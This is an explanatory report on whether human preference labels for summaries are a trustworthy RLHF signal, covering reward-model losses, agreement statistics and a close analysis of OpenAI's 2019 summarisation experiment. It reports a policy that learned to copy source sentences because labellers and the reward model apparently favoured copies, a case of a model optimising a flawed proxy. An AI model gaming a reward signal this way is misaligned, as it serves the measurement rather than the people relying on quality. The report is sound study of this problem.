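# Can human judgements of summary quality be trusted as a training signal?

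## How a labeller's choice becomes a reward, and how its reliability is measured

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pay people, known as labellers, to read two or more of a language model's outputs and pick the best. They train a second model to predict those picks, then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Summarisation was among the first language tasks to which researchers applied RLHF. It is also well suited to studying the method, because a reader with enough time can check a summary against its source.

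Labellers do not always have, or take, the time to read carefully. They can instead rely on surface heuristics, which are quick rules such as picking the longer summary or the one that repeats wording from the source, without checking whether it is right. The record shows only that a labeller preferred B to A, not whether they judged the summary's quality or something that tends to go with it. In a 2019 experiment at the AI company OpenAI, labellers favoured summaries copied from the source, perhaps because copying is quick to check, and the model learned to copy.

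The reliability of human labels matters because there is little else to correct them with. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, notes that automatic scores for generated text typically rest on word overlap or other crude rules, so many researchers treat human feedback as the gold standard. Yet the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent wrong ones among the common errors in preference data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that researchers must ask whether labels express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. When they removed the least consistent labellers from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The same order of questions applies to summaries, but the 18.6% figure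 does not, because harm is more contested than summary quality.

### From a Reddit post to a trained policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's successor to the 2019 experiment, includes a short post from a Reddit forum for dating advice. A 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle to the beach, he is "really nervous and excited", and he wants tips. In Summary A, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and he asks what to bring and what to do. Summary B includes the first ever date and the cycling, and describes him as "a bit nervous and excited". It takes "Would like some tips" from the post's title and ends with "Thanks!"

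Summary A leaves out that the man has never been on a date, the fact that explains the whole post. Summary B includes it but understates his nerves. B is also slightly longer and reuses some of the post's wording. A labeller could pick B after weighing all this carefully, or in a hurry after spotting a familiar phrase. Stiennon and colleagues don't report a choice for this pair, so suppose the labeller picks B. The post, the two summaries and the choice together make one preference label.

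In the earlier experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked labellers to mark each summary on a scale. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and the marks drifted as labellers got used to the changing outputs of the model in training. The team switched to asking for the best of four summaries, which also meant labellers could judge more summaries for each source text they read. The 2020 study used pairs.

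The next step turns labels into a reward model. This is a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $x$ is the post, $y_{\text{chosen}}$ is the summary that the labeller picked (B), $y_{\text{rejected}}$ is the other one (A), and $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The gap between two scores thus becomes a predicted probability that a labeller picks B. With equal scores that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If B leads by one point, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31; if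 A leads by one point, the loss is 1.31. Averaged over tens of thousands of pairs, lowering the loss means raising chosen summaries above rejected ones.

Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose among four summaries, so they used the loss $-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_b)} / \sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}\big)$, where $b$ marks the labeller's pick and the sum runs over all four summaries. With two options, it reduces to the pairwise loss. Both losses depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Stiennon and colleagues chose the constant that makes the average score of the dataset's human-written reference summaries zero.

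Neither formula includes the labeller's reasons. If 60% of labellers would pick B over A, the loss is lowest when B's reward exceeds A's by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. This is true whether the 60% read the post or only noticed a phrase from its title.

Finally the reward model trains the policy, which is the language model that writes the summaries. For each summary the policy earns

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

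Here $R$ is the full reward and $r(x,y)$ is still the reward model's score. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training writes summary $y$ for post $x$. $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the model the policy started from, which had learned to imitate human-written summaries through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the summaries that the policy writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the starting model's, so the subtracted term is called the KL penalty.

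In the main runs Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If training makes a summary 22,000 times more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 10, and the penalty takes half a point off the reward. They explain that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model trained. The penalty is the same for drift towards better summaries as for equal drift towards copied phrases.

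An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the policy in a repeated cycle. The policy writes summaries, each summary receives one reward for the whole text, and PPO adjusts the policy in small steps to make well-rewarded summaries more likely. The 2020 runs went through a million summaries, while the dataset of labels held 64,832 comparisons, so most of the rewards were for summaries that no labeller ever saw. If the reward model learned from the labels that summaries containing phrases from a post's title tend to win, it will reward the policy for using such phrases on every post.

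### Reliability and validity

Judgements are reliable if they match when repeated, whether by a second labeller or by the same labeller a week later. They are valid if they measure the intended quality, which for Stiennon and colleagues was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. Labellers who always pick the longer summary would agree every time, so their judgements would be perfectly reliable, but the validity of those judgements would depend on how often the longer summary is the better one.

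Labels with no reliability are random, so they cannot be valid, but reliable labels can still be invalid. Reliability is also easier to measure, which helps explain why papers report agreement between labellers more readily than validity. Measuring reliability takes a second person judging the same comparison, whereas measuring validity takes a standard from outside the group of labellers. For summaries, that standard is usually the careful judgement of an expert the researchers trust, often one of the study's authors.

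### The agreement statistics

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, or the agreement rate, which is the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice. It is a useful first check on any labelling project, but guessing also produces agreement, 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four. Labellers in the 2020 study agreed on 72% of pairs in the training data. In 2019, labellers picking the happiest of four story continuations agreed 38% of the time. To compare these figures, we must first subtract the agreement expected from guessing.

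Chance-corrected statistics measure how much labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Most subtract expected agreement from observed agreement, then divide the result by one minus expected agreement. A score of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and a score of one means it is perfect. The statistics differ in how they calculate expected agreement and in the data they can handle. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for language research, explains these differences.

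Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who label the same items, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It estimates chance agreement from how often each person uses each label, so if both say "fine" nine times in ten, most of their matching "fines" are attributed to chance. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two labellers per item, as long as every item gets the same number. For each item, it calculates the share of labeller pairs that agree. If five labellers choose among four summaries and their votes split three, one and one, three of the ten possible pairs agree and the item scores 0.3. Chance agreement is estimated from how often the whole group used each category.

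Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It divides the disagreement found among the labellers, $D_o$, by the amount that chance alone would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from one, so $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so on a seven-point scale a 6 against a 7 can count for far less than a 1 against a 7. Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing, which makes it the natural choice when labellers see different but overlapping batches, as they do in most large labelling projects.

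When one category dominates, Cohen's kappa can be low even though two labellers agree on most items. Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and Gwet's AC1 was designed to address it. Suppose two labellers check 100 summaries for factual errors (the numbers are invented). Each flags ten, but only three of these are the same. Both pass the same 83, so they agree on 86. Kappa puts chance agreement at $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ and comes out at 0.22. For two categories, AC1 puts chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the overall share of one category. That gives 0.18 here, and AC1 comes out at 0.83. The usual advice for lopsided data is to report AC1 beside kappa. The low kappa still reflects a real disagreement, because both labellers flagged only three of the 17 summaries that at least one of them flagged. A high AC1 therefore doesn't show that labellers identify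 errors reliably.

For preference labels the paradox mostly disappears. If the summaries appear in random order, "left" and "right" each win about half the time, and chance agreement with $k$ options is simply $1/k$. The corrected figure is then

$$K = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $A$ is the agreement rate. James lists this under its older name, the S coefficient of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein, from 1954. It turns the 72% on pairs into 0.44 and the 38% on four continuations into 0.17.

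The 2020 labels' reliability of 0.44 is ordinary for preference evaluations, which typically fall between 0.3 and 0.5, as Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) report in *Cross-replication Reliability*. Journals have often asked for 0.6, a threshold that goes back to a 1977 table of verbal grades, but Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo consider fixed thresholds unreasonable for crowdsourced work on subjective matters.

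A project can also increase reliability by pooling several people's ratings. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, collected two new sets of ratings of how similar pairs of words are, with 13 people per pair. Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts such gains: if one rating has reliability $R$, the average of $m$ ratings has reliability $mR/(1 + (m-1)R)$. It does not predict whether the pooled ratings are correct. Wong and Paritosh argue that anyone who uses pooled labels should report the reliability of the pool.

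Another way to raise measured agreement is to choose labellers who agree with each other. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept 12 to rate summaries. The best-matched pair among the 12 reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.268 for the best-matched pair among three researchers on the same task. But on part of the data, the workers' ratings matched expert judgements less closely than the team had expected, and the team concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness.

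### Labellers who share a cue

A small calculation can reproduce this pattern. Its inputs are invented and its outputs are arithmetic, not findings from any study.

Suppose labellers compare two summaries, one of which is better. A surface cue, such as copied wording, points to the better summary 60% of the time. On each comparison, a labeller follows the cue with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the labeller reads carefully and is right 80% of the time, whichever way the cue points. Labellers decide separately.

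Their accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.66$. When the cue favours the better summary, a labeller picks that summary with probability $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.94$, so two labellers agree with probability $0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887$. When the cue favours the worse summary, a labeller can pick the better one only by reading carefully. The probability of picking it is then $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$, and two labellers agree with probability $0.24^2 + 0.76^2 = 0.635$. Weighting the two agreement rates by 0.6 and 0.4 gives an overall rate of 79%, well above the labellers' 66% accuracy.

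Another group of labellers might also be right 66% of the time but make independent errors, meaning that one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

| | Shared cue | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller is right | 66% | 66% |
| Two labellers agree | 79% | 55% |
| Majority of three is right | 65% | 73% |
| Majority of a very large panel is right | 60% | almost always |

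Someone who saw only the agreement rates would prefer the labellers with the shared cue. Adding more of these labellers makes the majority choice slightly less accurate. Most votes follow the cue whether it is right or wrong, so a large panel always follows it and the minority who read carefully are outvoted. Reliability still improves as the panels grow. Two separate panels of three would agree 89% of the time, and two very large panels would always agree.

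Quality control based on agreement makes this worse. A labeller who always reads carefully is right 80% of the time but matches a typical colleague on only 60% of comparisons. One who always follows the cue is right 60% of the time but matches a typical colleague on 87%. A manager who dismisses whoever disagrees most will therefore dismiss the careful reader. Statistical models that estimate each labeller's skill from agreement have the same problem if they assume that labellers' errors are independent.

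A reward model that scored only the cue would predict 87% of these labels correctly, while one that scored true quality without error would predict 66%. Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts labels held back from training, so a reward model, too, would be rated higher for following the cue than for measuring quality.

Careful readers in this example agree with one another 68% of the time, while the labellers agree 79% of the time. Wong and colleagues recommend watching for this kind of gap. They suggest that if crowd workers agree much more than trusted annotators do on the same items, the workers may be colluding, or the guidelines may be too simple to capture the task.

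Pooling labels offers another check on whether a cue influenced the labellers but not the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common label of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single label. The agreement rates imply an expected figure of 78% if errors are independent and all comparisons are equally hard. The observed figure is close to this, which makes a strong cue of this kind unlikely. The check would not detect a cue that influenced both groups.

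### Comparing labellers with experts

Labellers in one group may agree because they share a heuristic or because they share good judgement, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. Comparing them with a second group that has better habits can help, if we know how much agreement between the groups to expect. The test below derives that number with elementary algebra, shown in full because it was worked out for this report rather than taken from a paper.

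Let there be $k$ options, one of them best, and let a labeller pick it with probability $p$. Rescale accuracy in the way that $K$ rescales agreement:

$$a = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. An expert picks the best option with probability $q$, which rescales to $b$. Assume that labellers and experts aim at the same best option, that their errors are independent, and that errors fall evenly on the $k - 1$ wrong options. A labeller and an expert agree if both are right or if both land on the same wrong option:

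$$A = pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{k-1}$$

Replacing $p$ with $1/k + a(1 - 1/k)$, and $q$ likewise, leaves $A = 1/k + (1 - 1/k)\,ab$, which means that $K = ab$. By the same reasoning two labellers have $K = a^2$ and two experts have $K = b^2$. Therefore

$$K_{\text{between}} = \sqrt{K_{\text{labellers}} \times K_{\text{experts}}}$$

Agreement rates can indicate whether two groups of labellers are judging the same thing, even if nobody knows which summary is really best. The comparison uses three rates, each corrected for chance: one within each group and one between the groups. If the between-group rate is lower than the square root of the product of the two within-group rates, the groups may be judging different things.

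This prediction can be checked on the invented labellers and a group of experts who are right 90% of the time and make independent errors. $K$ is 0.57 among the labellers and 0.64 among the experts, so the predicted $K$ between the groups is 0.61, or 80% agreement. The actual $K$ is 0.26, or 63% agreement. The shared cue raised agreement among the labellers but did not raise their agreement with the experts.

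Ziegler and colleagues' data on picking the happiest of four continuations pass this test. They report agreement of 38% between labellers, 62% between authors and 44% between an author and a labeller. The corrected figures are 0.17 for labellers and 0.49 for authors, from which the test predicts 47% agreement between an author and a labeller. The observed 44% has a margin of error of five points, so it shows no sign of a shortfall. The labellers were noisier than the authors but seem to have judged by the same standard. This is perhaps unsurprising, since cheerfulness is visible on the surface of a text.

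Wong and colleagues published a closely related test. They compute a version of kappa across two groups and divide it by the square root of the product of the groups' internal reliabilities. This adapts Charles Spearman's 1904 correction for attenuation, which estimates how strongly two measurements would correlate without the noise in each, and which also assumes uncorrelated errors. A result of 1 means that the groups agree as much as is possible given the noise within each. The team applied the test to judgements of facial expressions in the same videos by raters in three cities. For contentment, internal reliability was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, but there was no agreement between the two cities (−0.03), so each group had a consistent idea of contentment that the other did not share. For awe, agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within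 each city was only 0.12. The corrected figure was 0.69, so most of the disagreement between the cities was noise.

A shortfall could have other causes, most likely differences in difficulty between items. The derivation assumes that each group has the same accuracy on every item. The equation still holds if some items are harder, provided both groups find the same ones harder to the same degree, but it fails if the groups struggle with different items. Suppose that labellers are right on 95% of one half of the comparisons and 65% of the other half, while experts have the same two rates the other way round. Within each group $K$ is 0.45, so the test predicts 0.45 between them, but the true value is 0.27 even though nobody used a heuristic. Experts who know a subject well and labellers who know ordinary Reddit slang could differ in this way. Running the test separately on items grouped by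 topic or length would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The test is also subject to sampling error, because it combines three estimates and agreement among experts is often measured on a few dozen items. With more than two options, errors may cluster on one tempting wrong answer instead of spreading evenly. If that answer tempts only the labellers, it produces the shortfall the test should detect, but if it tempts both groups, it raises all three agreement rates.

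The method cannot detect that last case. If the experts follow the same cue as the invented labellers, and just as often, agreement is 79% among labellers, among experts and between the two groups. The test then shows no problem, although each person is right only 66% of the time.

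## The 2019 experiment in which labellers rewarded copied sentences

In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, labellers preferred summaries copied from the source to human-written ones, but the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. Either the labellers took a shortcut or the researchers asked for the wrong thing, and there is some evidence for both.

### The task and the instructions

Ziegler and colleagues started with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to continue text from the web. They trained it to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset (short for "too long; didn't read"), which includes the posters' own summaries, and news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which includes human-written summaries. The team cut each text to 500 tokens (words or parts of words), added "TL;DR:" at the end and had the model write up to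 75 more tokens. Even without further training, GPT-2 tends to follow that cue with a rough summary.

The main policy went straight from plain GPT-2 to reinforcement learning, without learning from human-written reference summaries. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained their model to imitate such summaries first. For comparison, the team also trained a supervised model, which only imitated the reference summaries, and a combined model, which imitated them first and then trained on labels.

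Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied 60,000 labels for the main policy on each dataset. For each label, a labeller chose one of four summaries. Under the short written instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the text's important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. A news summary was also bad if it contained a quotation that did not appear word for word in the article. The researchers added about 100 example comparisons of their own.

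The instructions didn't mention copying, and the rule about quotations gave labellers some reason to favour verbatim text. But the instructions did ask for more than accuracy, so OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), oversimplifies when it says that the team had only asked labellers to ensure accuracy. A labeller who followed the instructions closely would have marked down an accurate copy of unimportant sentences.

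The team collected the labels online, which means that labellers judged the policy's summaries while it was still in training. A reward model that has seen only plain GPT-2's summaries may misjudge the very different ones that the policy comes to write, and fresh labels reduce that risk. Training ran through two million summaries, and before the $n$-th of them the team needed

$$l(n) = L_0 + (L - L_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^2\right)$$

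labels, where $L_0$ is the number in hand when training begins, $L$ is the final total and $N$ is two million. Halfway through, three-quarters of the labels beyond the initial batch had to be in. If the labellers fell behind, training stopped and waited for them. The team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time from its starting point and on all the labels so far.

### What the policy learned to write

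By the end of training, the policy mostly copied sentences from the source (extractive summarisation) rather than rewording it (abstractive summarisation). The table shows how often each system copied whole sentences, and how many of its summaries of 30 texts from each dataset were accurate. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement.

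| | Reddit: sentences copied | Reddit: accurate | News: sentences copied | News: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 4% | 6/30 | 8% | 6/30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 8/30 | 16% | 19/30 |
| Combined model | 6% | 11/30 | 30% | 20/30 |
| Main policy | 71% | 26/30 | 98% | 29/30 |
| Reference summaries | 1% | no count | 3% | no count |

Thirty texts is a small sample, but the main differences are too large to be due to chance. For news, the 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 99% for the main policy and 46% to 78% for the supervised model. The supervised and combined models are too close to tell apart. Both paraphrased badly, often swapping names or combining parts of different sentences into a false statement.

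Summaries made of copied sentences are usually accurate, but they can miss the main point or drop a word that tells the reader how to take a sentence. Ziegler and colleagues print random samples, and two of them show these problems. In one Reddit post, the writer hated the seventh season of a television series. The policy copied four sentences that praise the early seasons and a favourite character, and left out the seventh season. In another post, the writer argues that nobody yet knows why a voting machine's count was off, and makes up an example in which a machine shows 120 votes and officials report 100. The policy copied the example without the "E.g." that introduces it, so anyone reading only the summary would take the 120 votes for fact.

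To compare the systems, the team showed labellers summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset. Three labellers judged the summaries of each text, and the majority decided the result. One system was lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source.

| Share of texts won by the first-named | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy against plain GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Main policy against supervised model | 97% | 80% |
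| Main policy against combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Main policy against reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Main policy against lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 against supervised model | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 against reference summaries | 97% | 89% |

Training with 60,000 labels and two million summaries produced a policy whose summaries labellers liked far better than human-written ones, but slightly less than those produced by a very simple rule. Small differences in these results mean little because training outcomes depend partly on chance. On Reddit posts, for example, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

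Ziegler and colleagues warn against reading the win rates as proof of quality, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same group of labellers who trained it. A high win rate shows that the reward model captured what these labellers choose and that the policy learned to produce it. The rate would be just as high if their choices had little to do with quality, because training pushes the policy towards any quirks in the labelling process. The team published samples partly so that readers could judge for themselves.

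The comparison between lead-3 and the reference summaries avoids this circularity because neither came from a model trained on the labels. Labellers still chose lead-3 for 97% of posts and 89% of articles. Their preference for copied text was therefore real, not a result of the policy exploiting the reward model.

Lead-3 beat the supervised model by the same margins as it beat the human-written reference summaries. On Reddit posts, the supervised model made unsupported claims in 22 of 30 summaries. If accuracy had decided the comparisons, and if the human summaries were accurate, they should have lost to lead-3 less often than the supervised model's summaries did. A 97% win rate for lead-3 leaves little room for such a difference, but the human summaries also did no better where the rate was 89%, which leaves more.

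The labellers' preferences also conflicted with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary. The combined model had the highest average ROUGE score of the trained systems on both datasets, but labellers preferred the main policy to the combined model on 80% of posts. ROUGE can't show whether the labellers were right, because it measures similarity to the reference summaries they rejected.

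### The missing greetings

Ziegler and colleagues call the policies "smart copiers" because the policies varied what they copied. In particular, they skipped preamble, the opening words of a source text that carry no content. The team counted a Reddit post as having preamble if it began with "hi", "hello", "hey", "ok", "okay" or "so", and a news article if it had a colon among its first three words, such as "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown".

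The main policy rarely copied preambles such as greetings. Its summaries opened with the first three words of the source for 28.3% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of the 3,762 posts with a preamble. For news articles, the rates were 77.6% overall and 1.4% for the 297 with a preamble.

Before any labeller had judged anything, plain GPT-2 already skipped preambles, so the main policy's skipping them does not by itself show that the reward model had learned to tell content from padding. Plain GPT-2 opened with the first three words of a post 1.3% of the time overall and never when the post had a preamble. For news, the rates were 10.4% and 1.0%. In one printed sample, a fan's post about a singer begins "Okay" and explains why it is on Reddit and not YouTube. Both models leave out that sentence and begin with the next paragraph, where the fan mentions being a musician.

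The mathematics of the KL penalty shows how the policy could have kept this habit without any help from the labels. For a given reward model, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model, here plain GPT-2. Suppose that the reward model gave the same high score to every copied summary, whatever it said. Training would then multiply the probability of every copied summary by the same factor. GPT-2 hardly ever copies a greeting but does sometimes copy from further down, so the trained policy would copy a great deal and still skip the greetings. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

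The skipped preambles are therefore consistent with either a reward model that understood content or one that only detected copying. Ziegler and colleagues say they cannot establish that it understood content. Comparing the reward model's scores for copied greetings and copied content would test this more directly.

The labellers don't seem to have minded greetings much. Lead-3 always copies a post's opening, and about one Reddit post in eight had a preamble by the team's definition. Lead-3 lost to the reference summary on only 3% of posts, so if the posts in the comparison were typical, it must have won on at least three-quarters of those with a preamble. This is only mild evidence, because a sentence that begins with "so" may still contain something important, as may the other two sentences that lead-3 copies.

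### Copying as a way to be accurate, or as a quick thing to check

The policy may have learned to copy because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labellers to penalise information that wasn't in the source but, perhaps mistakenly, didn't tell them to penalise copying. Plain GPT-2 sometimes copied, and the summaries it produced that way were accurate. Labellers chose those summaries, the reward model learned to score them highly, and the policy wrote more of them.

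The choices labellers had during training support this account. Most queries offered four summaries from the current policy, and some offered two from the policy and two from plain GPT-2, whose summaries were accurate only a fifth of the time. Labellers would seldom have seen a copied summary next to a good paraphrase, and later in training all four options might have been copies. Even a careful labeller who preferred paraphrase would often have had to choose a copy.

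The combined model also fits the pattern that labels made a model accurate when it could copy, but did little to teach it to paraphrase accurately. It had learned to paraphrase before reinforcement learning began, and the KL penalty discouraged it from drifting far from that style. Labels then raised the number of accurate summaries from 8 to 11 out of 30 on Reddit posts and from 19 to 20 out of 30 on news, gains that could easily be chance.

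This explanation doesn't account for why the labellers also rejected the human-written reference summaries. OpenAI reports that the researchers found those summaries accurate, and better than the copies at conveying the overall message. Labellers who cared only about accuracy should have rated them equal to the copies, which were also accurate, and labellers who cared about the message as well should have preferred them.

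The team's other explanation is that labellers checked for copying because it is fast. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source takes a few seconds, while judging a paraphrase requires reading both texts and comparing their meaning. OpenAI describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it" and points out that labellers want to work quickly. The rule is a fairly sound check on accuracy, but it fails when labellers use it instead of judging whether the copied sentences matter.

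This would explain why human summaries, which had almost no copied sentences, did as badly against lead-3 as the supervised model's unreliable summaries. It might also explain why, on Reddit posts, lead-3, which always copies, narrowly beat a policy that copied 71% of its sentences.

A preference for copying doesn't explain the result for news. There the policy copied 98% of its sentences, so labellers who looked only for copying should have split close to 50–50 between it and lead-3. Lead-3 won on 60% of the 1,024 articles, a gap far larger than the sampling error of about 1.6 points. The labellers must have used some other criterion as well. They may have read enough to notice that the first sentences of a news story usually carry its main points. Or they may have favoured text from the top of the page because it was quickest to find, which would be another shortcut.

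A careful labeller might also have had good reason to reject the reference summaries. The team shortened long articles to 500 tokens, but the human summaries covered whole articles. If a summary mentioned something from the missing part, a labeller who could see only the shortened article would be right to reject it, because the instructions prohibited information that doesn't appear in the text. This probably matters more for news than for Reddit posts, many of which are short.

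The human summaries from Reddit have problems of their own. The one for the post about the singer reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Few people would choose it over 54 words from the post itself, whether or not they were in a hurry. Length could also have influenced the labellers. In all three Reddit samples that the team prints, the copied summary is much longer than the human one, so a labeller who preferred longer summaries would make the same choices as one who preferred copies. When Stiennon and colleagues later checked their own labellers' preference for lead-3 over human news summaries by hand, they generally agreed with it.

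The claim that labellers took a shortcut therefore depends heavily on the researchers' opinion that the human summaries were better, for which they published no figures. They routinely labelled results themselves during the project because they trusted themselves to do it honestly, but they were uneasy about reporting those numbers and published only the accuracy counts. They inferred the shortcut from the summaries that won, without observing labellers at work, timing them or asking how they chose. The paper's abstract is suitably cautious, with "may" where OpenAI wrote "likely".

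The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Copying was the easiest way for the policy to be accurate, which is enough to explain why it learned to copy. The labellers' shortcut is a reasonable guess about why copies also beat human-written summaries, but this evidence doesn't confirm it.

### What the agreement rates add

The between-group test might detect a shortcut without anyone watching the labellers. It predicts how often the researchers and the labellers should agree if both groups judge the same quality and differ only in how noisy their judgements are. Ziegler and colleagues measured the rates needed for the test after the experiment, on a sample of 100 queries that five labellers had answered and two of the researchers then labelled. The table below lists the rates from the paper's appendix, with the test's prediction in the last row.

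| Agreement on the best of four | Happiest continuation | Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
| Predicted for a researcher and a labeller | 47% | 52% |

On the Reddit summaries, correcting agreement for chance gives 0.28 for labellers and 0.48 for researchers. The square root of their product is 0.37, which corresponds to a predicted agreement of 52%. The observed agreement is 38%, 14 points lower. The prediction combines two estimated rates, so it has an error of about two points. With that error included, the shortfall is roughly two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The happiest-continuation rates again pass the test.

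That looks like good evidence that the labellers shared a standard for summaries that the researchers did not hold, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues write that researchers agreed with labellers 38% of the time on sentiment (the happiest-continuation task) and 46% on Reddit summaries. In the appendix, those two numbers are the rates of agreement between pairs of labellers. Either someone took the numbers for the main text from the wrong row, or the row labels in the appendix are swapped.

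If the two rows should be swapped, the shortfall moves from summaries to the happiest-continuation task. Labellers then agree with one another on 38% of Reddit summaries, and the test predicts 47% agreement between researchers and labellers, close to the observed 46%. On the happiest-continuation task, the predicted rate becomes about 52%, while the observed rate is 38%.

The margins of error slightly favour the appendix as printed. Only 100 queries had labels from the researchers, so rates involving researchers would be expected to have wider margins, and in the appendix both do, at five points. It would be circular to favour the appendix because it is hard to see why people would share a mistaken idea of which continuation is happiest, since that assumes the pattern the test is meant to find. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first experiment, recall that its labellers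 had low agreement with researchers, but either 38% or 46% could count as low. The first experiment's team released some of its labels, and if these include queries that several labellers answered, anyone could recompute the agreement rate between labellers and find out which row is right.

Even if the appendix is accurate, the test provides little evidence about copying. All 100 queries came from plain GPT-2, which copied only about one sentence in 27 on Reddit posts, so labellers who favoured copied summaries would seldom have had one to choose. The shortfall in agreement would mean that labellers and researchers disagreed about ordinary, mostly inaccurate GPT-2 summaries, possibly because of some other cue or because the two groups found different posts difficult. Nobody measured agreement on the trained policy's summaries, which were mostly copied, or on news, where the copying was almost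 total.

### Why nobody noticed in time

Scale AI had a system for catching poor work. It taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers, who answered a large number of queries. Queries on which several labellers agreed became benchmark questions. Scale then mixed these into the real queries it sent to freelancers, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and dropped those who did badly on the benchmark. It also occasionally compared labels with a small set from the researchers.

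All the benchmark questions came from plain GPT-2. The real queries did too at the start of training, so a freelancer could not tell the two apart. As the policy began to copy, the real queries came to look different from the benchmark questions. A freelancer could then score well on the benchmark's loose paraphrases while judging copied summaries quite differently, deliberately or not. The benchmark contained few copies, so it could hardly test how people judged them.

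The benchmark's correct answers were also just the ones trusted labellers agreed on. If those labellers favoured copied text, the system, like the manager in the earlier example, would have dropped careful readers. There is no evidence about whether this happened. The occasional comparison with the researchers' labels could have revealed it only if the effect was large enough to show a pattern.

The short deadline for labels made these problems worse. Labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes because the training run needed them to continue. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, some of that person's choices might already have affected the reward model and, through it, the policy. The team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had finished, sometimes well after. Ziegler and colleagues blame these conditions for their failure to detect and penalise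 the labellers' reliance on copying.

The team also trained a policy offline, using 60,000 labels that were all for plain GPT-2's summaries. Comparing the online and offline policies doesn't isolate the effect of haste, because the team had expected to need online collection and gathered the offline labels under the same demand for speed. Labellers preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its introduction, and the researchers noticed that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. Online collection may have corrected the reward model's mistakes about new kinds of summary, but it may also have fitted the policy more closely to the labellers' liking for copies. The win rate can't separate these two effects because it comes from the same labellers.

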